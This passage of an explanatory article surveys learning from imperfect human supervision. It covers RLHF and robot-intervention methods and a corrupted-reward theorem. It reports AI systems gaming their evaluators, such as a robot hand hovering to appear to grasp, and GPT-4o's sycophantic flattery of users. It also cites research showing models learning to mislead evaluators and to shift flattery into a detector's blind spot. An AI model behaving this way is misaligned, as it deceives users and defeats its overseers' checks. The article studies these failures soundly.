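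Christiano and colleagues expected people to make mistakes, so they designed their software to allow for 10 per cent of answers being random. Random answers make a supervisor's preferences harder to detect but don't reverse them. Someone who always recognises the better clip but answers one time in ten at random still picks it 95 per cent of the time. On the simulated robot tasks, training usually needed between the same number and twice as many comparisons from people as from an error-free source.

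### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI reports that the robot hand, which was supposed to grasp objects, instead moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but this doesn't require intention, and neither did the takeovers that the simulated car provoked.

A flat picture shows an object's direction from the camera but gives few clues to its distance. A gripper hovering in front of a ball can cover the same part of the picture as a gripper closed around it. The resulting error is systematic because the supervisor will misjudge this scene whenever it comes up, and so will a second supervisor who looks at the same picture.

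Suppose supervisors prefer a clip of the hovering gripper to a clip of the gripper still reaching for the ball in 90 per cent of comparisons. The reward model then scores hovering about 2.2 higher than reaching. More comparisons make this estimate more precise but don't correct the supervisors' mistake. The allowance for random answers raises the gap to about 2.8, because the software treats some of the 10 per cent of answers favouring reaching as random.

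Asking for new comparisons during training does not fix the gripper's behavior either. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons collected beforehand, a policy playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to extremely long rallies. A supervisor asked for new comparisons can see these rallies and mark them down, but one who sees the hovering gripper marks it up again.

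The software also trains several reward models and shows people the clips on which the models' predictions differ most. If people consistently misjudge hovering, all the models will probably learn to rate it highly, and the software is then unlikely to show people more clips of it.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, so supervisors could see the gap between the gripper and the object. OpenAI mentions no change to the learning algorithm and does not give success rates before and after the fix.

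### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

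OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

During training, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and included newer data.

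Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, and the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

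OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn users' approval, and the A/B test measured their approval again, so it was not an independent check of success. A model that earned its ratings by flattery would do well in both training and the test. Showing the flat picture of the gripper to more people would have had the same weakness.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first.

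### How firmly OpenAI blames the ratings

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement published in the week of the withdrawal, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI is more cautious in its longer account of 2 May, where it calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part" in combination with the others. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift.

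This suggests that the ratings probably contributed, but does not establish that they did. To find out how much they mattered, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the ratings and compare the two models. It has not published such a comparison.

A small change in the weights can favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 60 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.66. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Neither signal has become less accurate, so testing each separately would not reveal the problem.

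### How training enlarges a bias

The gripper's reward measured what people saw, and part of the chatbot's reward measured what they liked. Both usually go along with doing the task well, but training favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour for which the two come apart. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far this can go. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which for chatbots usually means preference learning.) In an idealised form of this training, the probability of answer y to prompt x becomes proportional to

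π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)).

Here π_base is the model before training, r is the learned reward, and β measures how strongly training pursues that reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees 30 per cent of the time. If the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than the reward for correcting the user, the model agrees 54 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 90 per cent at β = 3, where a higher β means stronger training. People need to prefer the agreeing answer in only 73 per cent of comparisons to produce this gap in reward. If the reward for correcting the user is 1 higher instead, agreement falls to 14 per cent at β = 1, and falls further as β rises.

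Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the rest.

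A reward model can therefore make a chatbot more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority of them. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers instructed a model to write answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user, and answers it wrote without those instructions might score differently.

Training can also make the supervisor's job harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that after a model had learned from human feedback, its answers were hardly more accurate, but evaluators made more errors in judging them.

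### Whether people really prefer agreement

The explanation so far assumes that people reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but much of this preference occurred where the user was right.

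The results change for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own prompts, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to capture diverse values, the difference was 2.3 points against it.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are more likely to reward agreement when they rate responses to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT's ratings come from users who wrote the prompts themselves. The Chatbot Arena result fits the conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because the collections differ in too many other ways.

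Preference learning may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, the models were already about as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Their scores at that earlier stage were always at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

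This weakens the general claim that human approval makes chatbots sycophantic, but it is less informative about GPT-4o. The models studied had 3 to 8 billion parameters and learned from prepared datasets of comparisons, whereas OpenAI used ratings from its own users. Other chatbots had written many of the example answers, so those chatbots' earlier preference training may have indirectly affected the data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule this out.

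### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy is still common. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on questions about language research in which the user first states an opinion. With no special instructions, the model agreed with the user 71.7 per cent of the time. When told to put accuracy first, it agreed 54.8 per cent of the time. Agreeing and disagreeing equally often would give 50 per cent.

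The instructions also helped the model resist pressure. After a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the default model answered 59.6 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81.9 per cent for the instructed model. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with different versions of the model, they rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

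Versions instructed to be sycophantic did not earn significantly better ratings than the default. People seem to have penalised independence without rewarding extra flattery, so approval may level off as flattery increases. In that case, ratings would do more to preserve a model's existing sycophancy than to increase it, at least with users like these.

Memory may add to the problem. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect across 14 models. Placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

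Such percentages are hard to compare between studies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that measured sycophancy depends on how a test words the user's input, and that the software that scores it has often not been validated against human judgement. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, so its results may not hold for larger ones.

### Blind spots nobody has identified

Both failures were fairly simple to remedy once people understood them. White lines helped evaluators see that the gripper was only hovering, and a sycophancy test can show that a chatbot is flattering its users. More generally, a second camera, an expert or an independent success check can catch what the first supervisor misses.

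Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest remedy for sycophancy, a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the example where agreement earns a reward 1 higher than correction, a penalty of 1 returns the model to agreeing 30 per cent of the time. The penalty requires software that reliably detects agreement, and the researchers warn that the model can learn during training to exploit the detector's systematic errors.

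Suppose the detector recognises open agreement but misses a subtler kind, such as accepting the user's false premise without comment. Before training, the model agrees openly in 24 per cent of answers and subtly in 6 per cent. The penalty of 1 applies only to open agreement.

| | Before training | After training, no penalty | After training, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open agreement | 24% | 72% | 11% |
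| Subtle agreement | 6% | 18% | 56% |
| All agreement | 30% | 90% | 67% |

These figures use β = 3. The penalty is better than nothing, but closing the known blind spot has moved most of the error into the unknown one. Agreement has still more than doubled, although the detector would show it falling from 24 to 11 per cent.

A second supervisor helps with an unknown blind spot only if the two supervisors make different mistakes. If each misses 30 per cent of faults and their errors are unrelated, 9 per cent get past both, but if they look at the same misleading picture, both may miss the same 30 per cent. Feedback from many ChatGPT users has the same problem if they all enjoy being agreed with. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in a rater's own state can also bias comparisons, and a test for sycophancy would not be designed to find that bias.

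Independent success checks are more promising because they don't require anyone to know why the supervisor is wrong. If a simulator measures whether the object rises when the gripper lifts, a hovering gripper fails the check no matter how it looks on camera. But the check catches errors only in the part of the task it measures.

Two results show how narrow that protection can be for chatbots. One model that Yang and colleagues tested, OLMo 3, went from agreeing with users' opinions 81.8 per cent of the time to 93.5 per cent during a final stage of training that rewarded answers software could verify. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with advice from different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Another language model scored the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions. Checking only the emails would therefore not have revealed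 the large difference in how well the versions resisted pressure.

Experts can sometimes sense a fault they cannot name, as OpenAI's testers did. OpenAI now says such doubts can block a release. It does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how much weight to give a vague warning.

OpenAI identified the problem with GPT-4o about two days after the release, partly from user feedback. That worked because users could see enough of the change and disliked it. If they had liked the new behaviour and seen nothing wrong with it, their feedback would have counted as evidence that the update was good.

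## Robots that outperform the people correcting them

A robot can learn from poor corrections without copying them if its score comes from something other than the supervisor's steering. In HIL-SERL, the system whose robots fitted parts to a computer motherboard, the score comes from a separately trained success classifier. HIL-SERL is the strongest evidence so far that real robots can outperform the corrections they learned from.

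### The same corrections used in two ways

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections. For ten of their twelve tasks, both methods got the same number of demonstrations and attempts, and a similar number of interventions per attempt. They tested each policy 100 times on each task. The table shows four of the tasks and the average over all twelve.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success, copying | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, copying | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
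|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average, all tasks | | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

HIL-SERL's average success rate was 101 per cent higher than copying's, and its robots were about 1.8 times faster. Every task except the timing belt took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. A robot that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, but that hardly affects the comparison.

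Corrections are impractical in the other two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan. The researchers trained the copying policies for these tasks on 50 and 200 demonstrations, more than HIL-SERL used. Without these two tasks, copying averages 54.2 per cent and HIL-SERL's advantage falls from 101 to about 85 per cent.

The gain in speed comes from discounting, which makes the critic prefer quicker routes to success.

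The robots still needed people to learn the tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, HIL-SERL succeeded 100 per cent of the time on the flipping task, 48 per cent on the memory card task and never on the dashboard task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed every time on all three. On the harder tasks, corrections seem to have shown the robot situations it would not have found by itself.

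Luo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made better use of these corrections than copying did. But they did not measure the quality of the corrections or compare good supervisors with bad ones, so their results don't show how bad a supervisor can be before HIL-SERL stops working.

### When the success classifier is wrong

HIL-SERL moves much of the supervisor's burden to the classifier. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, warn that a classifier that reaches 95 per cent precision before training can still make many mistakes once the robot starts using it.

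In Zhao and colleagues' system, a classifier checks every image, and an attempt ends as soon as it reports success. Suppose it wrongly reports success for 1 per cent of images that show failure, and a failing attempt lasts 100 steps. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster in similar scenes, which would lower this figure but would also make the errors systematic, so a policy could learn to reach the scenes that the classifier mislabels.

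To fix this, the supervisor corrects false labels with a foot pedal during training, and the classifier is retrained on the corrected labels. This makes the classifier more accurate but less independent of the supervisor, because it now learns any mistake the supervisor makes in judging success.

### Learning only from when people take over

RLIF uses no success classifier and penalises only the step before each takeover. Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed the mistake but has not shown the car how to avoid it.

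To study this, they simulated supervisors whose judgement was separate from their steering. The supervisor steers according to a policy π_exp, but judges actions by the values Q_ref of a different policy, π_ref, which may be much better. The robot's policy is π, and the probability of a takeover in situation s is

β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

The supervisor therefore usually takes over when their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a margin δ. When β is 0.95, the supervisor makes the wrong choice about one time in 20, either by missing a bad action or by interrupting an acceptable one.

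### How good the robot can become

Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best possible one. Write V\* for the expected total reward of the best policy on the real task, V for that of the learned policy, and V_ref and V_exp for those of the supervisor's judgement and steering policies. The bound is

V\* − V ≤ min{V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp} + δε/(1 − γ).

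The first term is the smaller of two shortfalls, that of the supervisor's judgement and that of their steering. The second term covers mistakes too small to cause a takeover. ε is the larger of the two rates at which the learned policy departs from the supervisor's policies, and γ is the discount factor. For DAgger, the first term is V\* − V_exp, which depends only on the supervisor's steering.

Suppose V\* is 100, V_ref is 95 and V_exp is 60, with δ = 0.02, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The second term is 0.02 × 0.5/0.01 = 1. RLIF's policy would fall short of V\* by at most 6, and DAgger's by at most 41.

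The proof requires β to be above 0.5, so that bad actions lead to more takeovers than good ones. The policy with the fewest takeovers then keeps every action within δ of the one the supervisor judges best. It loses at most δ at each step where it acts differently, and the discounted losses add up to at most δε/(1 − γ).

However, the theorem does not cover the supervisor in this example. In the proof, the supervisor also takes over when the robot's action is worse than the one π_ref would choose. The theorem assumes that the supervisor's own steering would not trigger takeovers under this rule, so V_exp can be at most δ/(1 − γ), or 2, below V_ref. The example violates this assumption because V_ref is 95 and V_exp is 60.

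The simulated supervisors follow a weaker rule, comparing the robot's action only with their own. A robot that steered exactly as badly as its supervisor would trigger only mistaken takeovers, and the penalty would not train it to steer better.

The main idea still holds if the supervisor compares the robot with π_ref alone. By the same argument, the shortfall is then at most V\* − V_ref + δε/(1 − γ), or 6 in the example, however badly the supervisor steers. So the supervisor has to recognise that a better action exists, even if they cannot perform it.

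Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger because the upper bound on its shortfall is lower, but a lower bound of this kind does not guarantee that the shortfall itself is smaller. The bound also assumes that training has found the best policy for the penalties, which may take more attempts than a supervisor has time to watch.

### Judgement matters more than steering

In simulation, Luo and colleagues varied the supervisor's steering on three tasks: turning a pen in a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. The pen scores are success rates in per cent. For walking and hopping, a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

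| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on judgement | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walking | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

When takeovers were based on judgement, RLIF's policies did far better than supervisors who steered badly. The researchers also started each policy with 10 to 50 recordings from an expert data set, but merely copying these recordings gave scores of 44.5 on walking and 64.8 on hopping, so copying them does not explain RLIF's scores. With HG-DAgger, adding corrections from the weakest supervisors led to lower scores than copying the recordings alone.

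RLIF did much worse when takeovers were random, because random penalties don't indicate which actions are bad. On the pen task, it averaged 35.1 across three levels of supervisor, compared with about 54 for both HG-DAgger and plain copying.

With random takeovers by a strong supervisor, RLIF still scored 106.5 on walking. This is probably because RLIF also trains on the supervisor's steps without penalising them, so the critic can learn to assign higher values to good steering. RLIF therefore does not learn only from the timing of takeovers.

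Luo and colleagues also weakened the supervisor's judgement on the walking task. When the judgement came from a policy that scored about 110, RLIF scored 109.0 with steering from a policy that scored about 110 and 102.9 with steering from one that scored about 20. When the judgement came from a policy that scored about 10 and the steering from the one that scored about 20, RLIF scored only 33.6. RLIF can therefore make up for a supervisor who steers badly much better than for one who does not recognise bad walking.

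A real person supervised the last two tests. A robot arm inserted the peg in all 20 test attempts after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. After seven rounds, another policy unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20 attempts. Training for each task started from five deliberately imperfect demonstrations. A reward for unfolding cloth is hard to write by hand, so the task suits RLIF. But 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86 per cent.

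### Copying people only where they are consistent

RLIF mostly ignores the quality of corrections, although some are good. Zhao and colleagues' method, SiLRI, copies people closely where their actions are consistent and relies on the critic where those actions vary.

The software first estimates the average human action a_h in each situation and the spread σ of the human actions around it. It then trains the robot's action a to minimise

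[λ‖a − a_h‖² − Q(s, a)] / (λ + 1).

The weight λ depends on the situation. The policy mostly copies people when λ is large and mostly follows the critic when λ is close to zero. Training raises λ where the squared distance ‖a − a_h‖² exceeds 6σ + 0.1 and lowers it elsewhere.

Suppose the squared distance between the robot's action and the average human action is 0.5. If people nearly always do the same thing and σ is 0.05, the limit is 0.4, so training pulls the robot's action towards theirs. If people vary more and σ is 0.2, the limit is 1.3, so the robot can follow the critic.

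Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with real robots and report that it took at most half as long as HIL-SERL to reach 90 per cent success. One task, which people also found difficult, was to pick up a decorative knot and hang it on a small hook. SiLRI's success rate on this task reached a stable 100 per cent after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger's fell to 40 per cent as the supervisor added more poor corrections.

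They also had a skilled and an unskilled person supervise a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object. The skilled person took 99 steps on average to finish an attempt, and the unskilled person took 125. Late in training, SiLRI averaged about 74 per cent success across the two supervisors and was fairly stable. HG-DAgger averaged 63 per cent, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 40 per cent. This is one of the few direct tests of supervisor skill on a real robot, though each supervisor trained each method only once.

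SiLRI uses inconsistency as a sign of error, so it handles random errors better than systematic ones. If every supervisor pushes the object from the same bad side, σ is small and SiLRI copies them more closely. Disagreement between supervisors helps, because pushes from both the left and right increase σ and leave the choice to the critic.

Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of interventions was critical for all the reinforcement learning methods they tested, so their supervisors followed a written procedure. They completed the task themselves in the first three to five attempts, then usually let the robot explore, even after a large error. If the same large error happened twice in the same place, they stepped in earlier the next time. After five failures in a row, they demonstrated the whole task again. The researchers admit that people cannot follow these rules strictly, but the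 good results depend partly on supervisors trying to follow them.

### Allowing for inconsistent timing

Zhang and colleagues, who measured how much takeover times vary, designed their method GAINS to handle that variation. If a supervisor sometimes interrupts a movement and sometimes lets it succeed, an ordinary critic estimates only the average of two quite different outcomes. GAINS instead estimates a range of possible outcomes and how likely each one is.

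During training, the robot compares several actions and picks the one with the highest average over its worse outcomes. Suppose a fast movement scores 10 in seven of ten attempts and 0 in the other three, while a careful movement always scores 6. The fast movement has the higher overall average, 7, but it averages only 5.7 over its worst seven outcomes, so the robot chooses the careful one. GAINS also discards the highest estimates when it trains the critics, because critics tend to overestimate.

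Zhang and colleagues report that GAINS had a success rate 22 per cent higher than RLIF's, with the largest difference on harder tasks. On a simulated task in which a robot arranges boxes, GAINS succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts, which they describe as a 44 per cent improvement over RLIF and a 67 per cent improvement over HIL-SERL. In the simulated tasks, people chose when to intervene but trained policies steered the robot, so these tests did not include clumsy corrections. On the real robots, people also did the steering.

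It is unclear how much of the gain comes from handling inconsistent people. On the box task, the success rate fell by 13.4 per cent when the researchers removed the cautious choice of actions, and by 30.7 per cent when they removed a change that lets the critic learn faster from rare, large rewards. That second change would help with any task that rewards only success, even if the supervisor were perfectly consistent.

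Estimating a range of outcomes also does not correct a constant delay, because GAINS cannot detect that a supervisor is always late.

### A bonus that does not reward takeovers

Q-OIL, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, treats human corrections as hints about where to explore. It gives every step of human steering a small bonus so that the robot tries similar actions. The reward for success then determines whether the robot keeps those actions. This suits the people in the study, whose corrections were often poor but still more useful than random exploration.

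A bonus for human steering could easily teach the robot to seek takeovers, as HACO's car seems to have done when it had no penalty. Suppose success is worth 1, each step of human steering earns a bonus of 0.1, and the supervisor steers for 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses are worth about 1.8 just before the takeover. A mistake that leads to a takeover would then be worth more than finishing the task.

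Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics. The task critic, Q_task, learns only from success. The optimistic critic learns from success and the bonus, but uses the task critic's estimate for everything after the current step:

target for Q_opt = task reward + bonus + γ Q_task(next situation, next action).

The policy follows the optimistic critic. A human step therefore gets its bonus of 0.1, while the robot's step before the takeover gets none, because that step's future value comes from the task critic. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. Success stayed stable with two critics but fell with larger bonuses when they used only one.

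The separation is imperfect because a neural network gives similar estimates for similar situations, so part of the bonus can spread to robot steps that resemble human ones. Even with two critics, a rescue can still inflate the value of an earlier mistake if the supervisor goes on to finish the task, because the reward for success passes back through the task critic.

On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. It also improved a large pretrained model that controlled two arms. In 30 attempts to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in half, while a method that combines copying with reinforcement learning never succeeded. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the other method 30 per cent, but each made only ten attempts.

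### Hesitation after a takeover

Controlling a humanoid robot takes more work than steering a robot arm with a mouse. In *ROVE* (2026), the operator wears a headset and motion-capture equipment, and has to match the robot's posture before taking over. Even skilled operators then often hesitate or pull the robot's hands back while they adjust, so a robot that copies the whole intervention also learns to hesitate.

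ROVE divides each intervention into an adaptation stage, when the operator is still adjusting, and a recovery stage, when the task moves forward again. It gives each ordinary step a reward of −1 and applies a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage rather than at the takeover. If the recovery takes 100 more steps, its first step has a value of about −100, while the hesitant steps just before it have values of about −600. Training therefore favours the recovery over the hesitation.

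ROVE's critic also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose similar situations lead equally often to a result of −100 and a result of −500. An ordinary average would be −300, but a critic that gives nine times as much weight to errors where its estimate is too low would estimate −140. The higher estimate is reasonable when the bad result came from a clumsy operator and the robot could do better. If the good result was luck, the estimate is too high.

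The software uses these values to label each short sequence of actions as better or worse than expected, and trains the policy with the labels as an extra input. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0 to 80.0 per cent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and the robot often hesitated when using it.

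Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding model, π∗0.6, is a larger example of learning from mixed experience. Its training method, RECAP, also labels actions by whether they led to better results than expected. But according to *ROVE*, RECAP treats corrective actions as good. π∗0.6 is therefore better evidence for robots learning from their own failures at scale than for robots learning from bad corrections. ROVE had a higher average success rate than RECAP on the two humanoid tasks.

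### Why two of the methods failed in other tests

Teegavarapu and colleagues' tests with four real supervisors seem to contradict the earlier successes. RLIF and HIL-SERL had both outperformed HG-DAgger in their own tests, but here they failed to learn two simulated tasks within the allowed number of steps, while HG-DAgger learned at least part of what it needed.

RLIF's supervisors can partly explain this. Its simulated supervisors reacted to single bad actions, while Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants reacted to lost progress, so RLIF's penalties fell closer to the mistakes. But real people also supervised RLIF when it learned to insert a peg and unfold a cloth, so the timing of human interventions does not always stop it from learning.

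Task length probably matters too. RLIF's peg attempts lasted at most 50 steps, while the longer of the two simulated tasks took about 400. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 400 steps away keeps about 2 per cent of its value. This particularly affects HIL-SERL, whose main reward comes at the end.

HIL-SERL also had trouble in Zhao and colleagues' tests, where objects could move by up to 30 centimetres along each axis and the robot could turn freely. After 65 minutes of training, it failed in all 15 attempts to hang the knot. It succeeded in 93 per cent of attempts to close a rubbish bin, so poor setup alone does not explain the failures. The researchers attribute them to the large space the robot had to explore. Luo and colleagues' robots, by contrast, started each attempt within a limited area.

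The amount of training may explain why HG-DAgger performed better. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it outperformed the reinforcement learning methods for the first ten minutes but did not maintain a high success rate as training continued. A copying policy can use a correction as soon as it is recorded, whereas a critic first has to learn from many outcomes. Copying is therefore likely to look better if researchers stop early, though reinforcement learning may overtake it if they continue for two hours.

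Teegavarapu and colleagues' real-robot tests fit this explanation. HIL-SERL did not learn within the smaller number of steps there either, so on one task they gave the comparison methods more steps, and those methods then had some success. The failures therefore show that HIL-SERL can be slow, but not that imperfect supervisors prevent it from learning. To separate the causes, someone would have to run RLIF, HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on the same tasks until none improved further, once with supervisors who react to single actions and once with people.

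The ranking of the methods is also uncertain because each group compared its own method with older ones. RLIF and HIL-SERL each beat HG-DAgger, SiLRI beat HIL-SERL, and GAINS and Q-OIL beat both RLIF and HIL-SERL. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own method, and they choose tasks that show the problem it was designed to solve.

SiLRI's robots closed a rubbish bin and plugged in a USB connector faster than the people who had steered them, and GAINS's policies needed fewer steps than human demonstrations. These people were working by remote control, so the comparison needs some care. An unskilled operator could learn to hang the knot with a few minutes of practice, while the robot needed about an hour.

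### What the supervisor still has to get right

Each method tolerates some errors by relying on something else. In the table, "success labels" are judgements by a classifier or a person of whether the task was done.

| Method | Supervisor errors it tolerates | What still has to be right | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Slow or clumsy corrections | Success labels; interventions that leave the robot enough to do alone | 100% success on twelve tasks, compared with 49.7% for copying |
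| RLIF | Poor corrective actions | Takeovers must be more likely when the robot acts badly | Walking score of 102.9 with a supervisor who scored about 20 |
| SiLRI | Corrections that vary in similar situations | Success labels; corrections must be good where people are consistent | 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed |
| GAINS | Takeovers at inconsistent times | Success labels; takeovers must still indicate bad behaviour on average | 22% higher success than RLIF |
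| Q-OIL | Poor corrections and strategies that differ from the robot's | Success labels; human steering must often lead somewhere useful | 10–50% higher success than other methods on a real arm |
| ROVE | Hesitation after a takeover and corrections of mixed quality | Success labels; the end of the hesitation | Success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% and from 56.7% to 86.7% |
| RECAP (π∗0.6) | Few errors in corrections, which it treats as good | Corrective actions; judgements of results | A robot that folds laundry in real homes and makes espresso |

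## Proofs about learning from unreliable rewards and irrational people

RLIF's bound holds only if takeovers are more likely when the robot acts badly. Several theorems show why any method that learns from an imperfect supervisor needs some assumption like this, and what extra information could make learning safer.

### Errors that more data can and cannot correct

Suppose a robot can hold a part with grip A, which succeeds in 55 per cent of attempts, or grip B, which succeeds in 45 per cent. A supervisor labels each attempt good or bad, and a random 30 per cent of the labels are wrong. Grip A then gets a good label in 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52 per cent of attempts, and grip B in 48 per cent. The wrong labels shrink the difference from 10 percentage points to 4, but grip A still gets more good labels.

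The number of attempts needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so about six times as many attempts (1/0.4² = 6.25) make up for the wrong labels. If 45 per cent of the labels were wrong, it would take 100 times as many, and at 50 per cent the labels would contain no information.

Now suppose the supervisor makes no random errors but cannot see the underside of the part, which grip B often scratches. Grip B succeeds in 45 per cent of attempts, drops the part in 5 per cent and scratches it in 50 per cent. The supervisor labels the scratched parts as good, so grip B gets a good label 95 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for grip A. More attempts would make the 95 per cent estimate more precise but would not reveal that grip B is worse.

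A systematic error can reverse the ranking of the two grips even if it hides only some failures. If the supervisor still mislabels 30 per cent of all attempts with grip A, but the only error with grip B is mistaking 30 per cent of failures for successes, grip B gets a good label in 61.5 per cent of attempts and ranks above grip A.

### When any reward could be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study systematic errors in their most general form. Each situation s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the robot receives only an observed reward,

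R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

The function C_s describes the error in that situation. If the label is right, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. If the supervisor approves of whatever happens there, C_s turns every reward into 1. The error is the same each time the robot returns to s.

A policy's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would. Suppose the designers know nothing about the errors or the true rewards, so that any combination is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

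The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which every true reward R(s) becomes 1 − R(s) and the errors change so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose a robot can keep a peg in a hole or on a table for 100 steps, and observes a reward of 1 per step for the hole and 0 for the table. If these rewards are correct in one world, the robot observes the same rewards in the mirror world, where the peg belongs on the table and every observed reward is the reverse of the true one.

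The robot cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it keeps the peg in the hole for G steps, it earns a true reward of G in the first world and 100 − G in the second. The best policy earns 100 in either world, so the robot's regret is 100 − G in the first and G in the second, which means it is at least 50 in one of them. In the worst case, the robot does no better than one that chooses at random.

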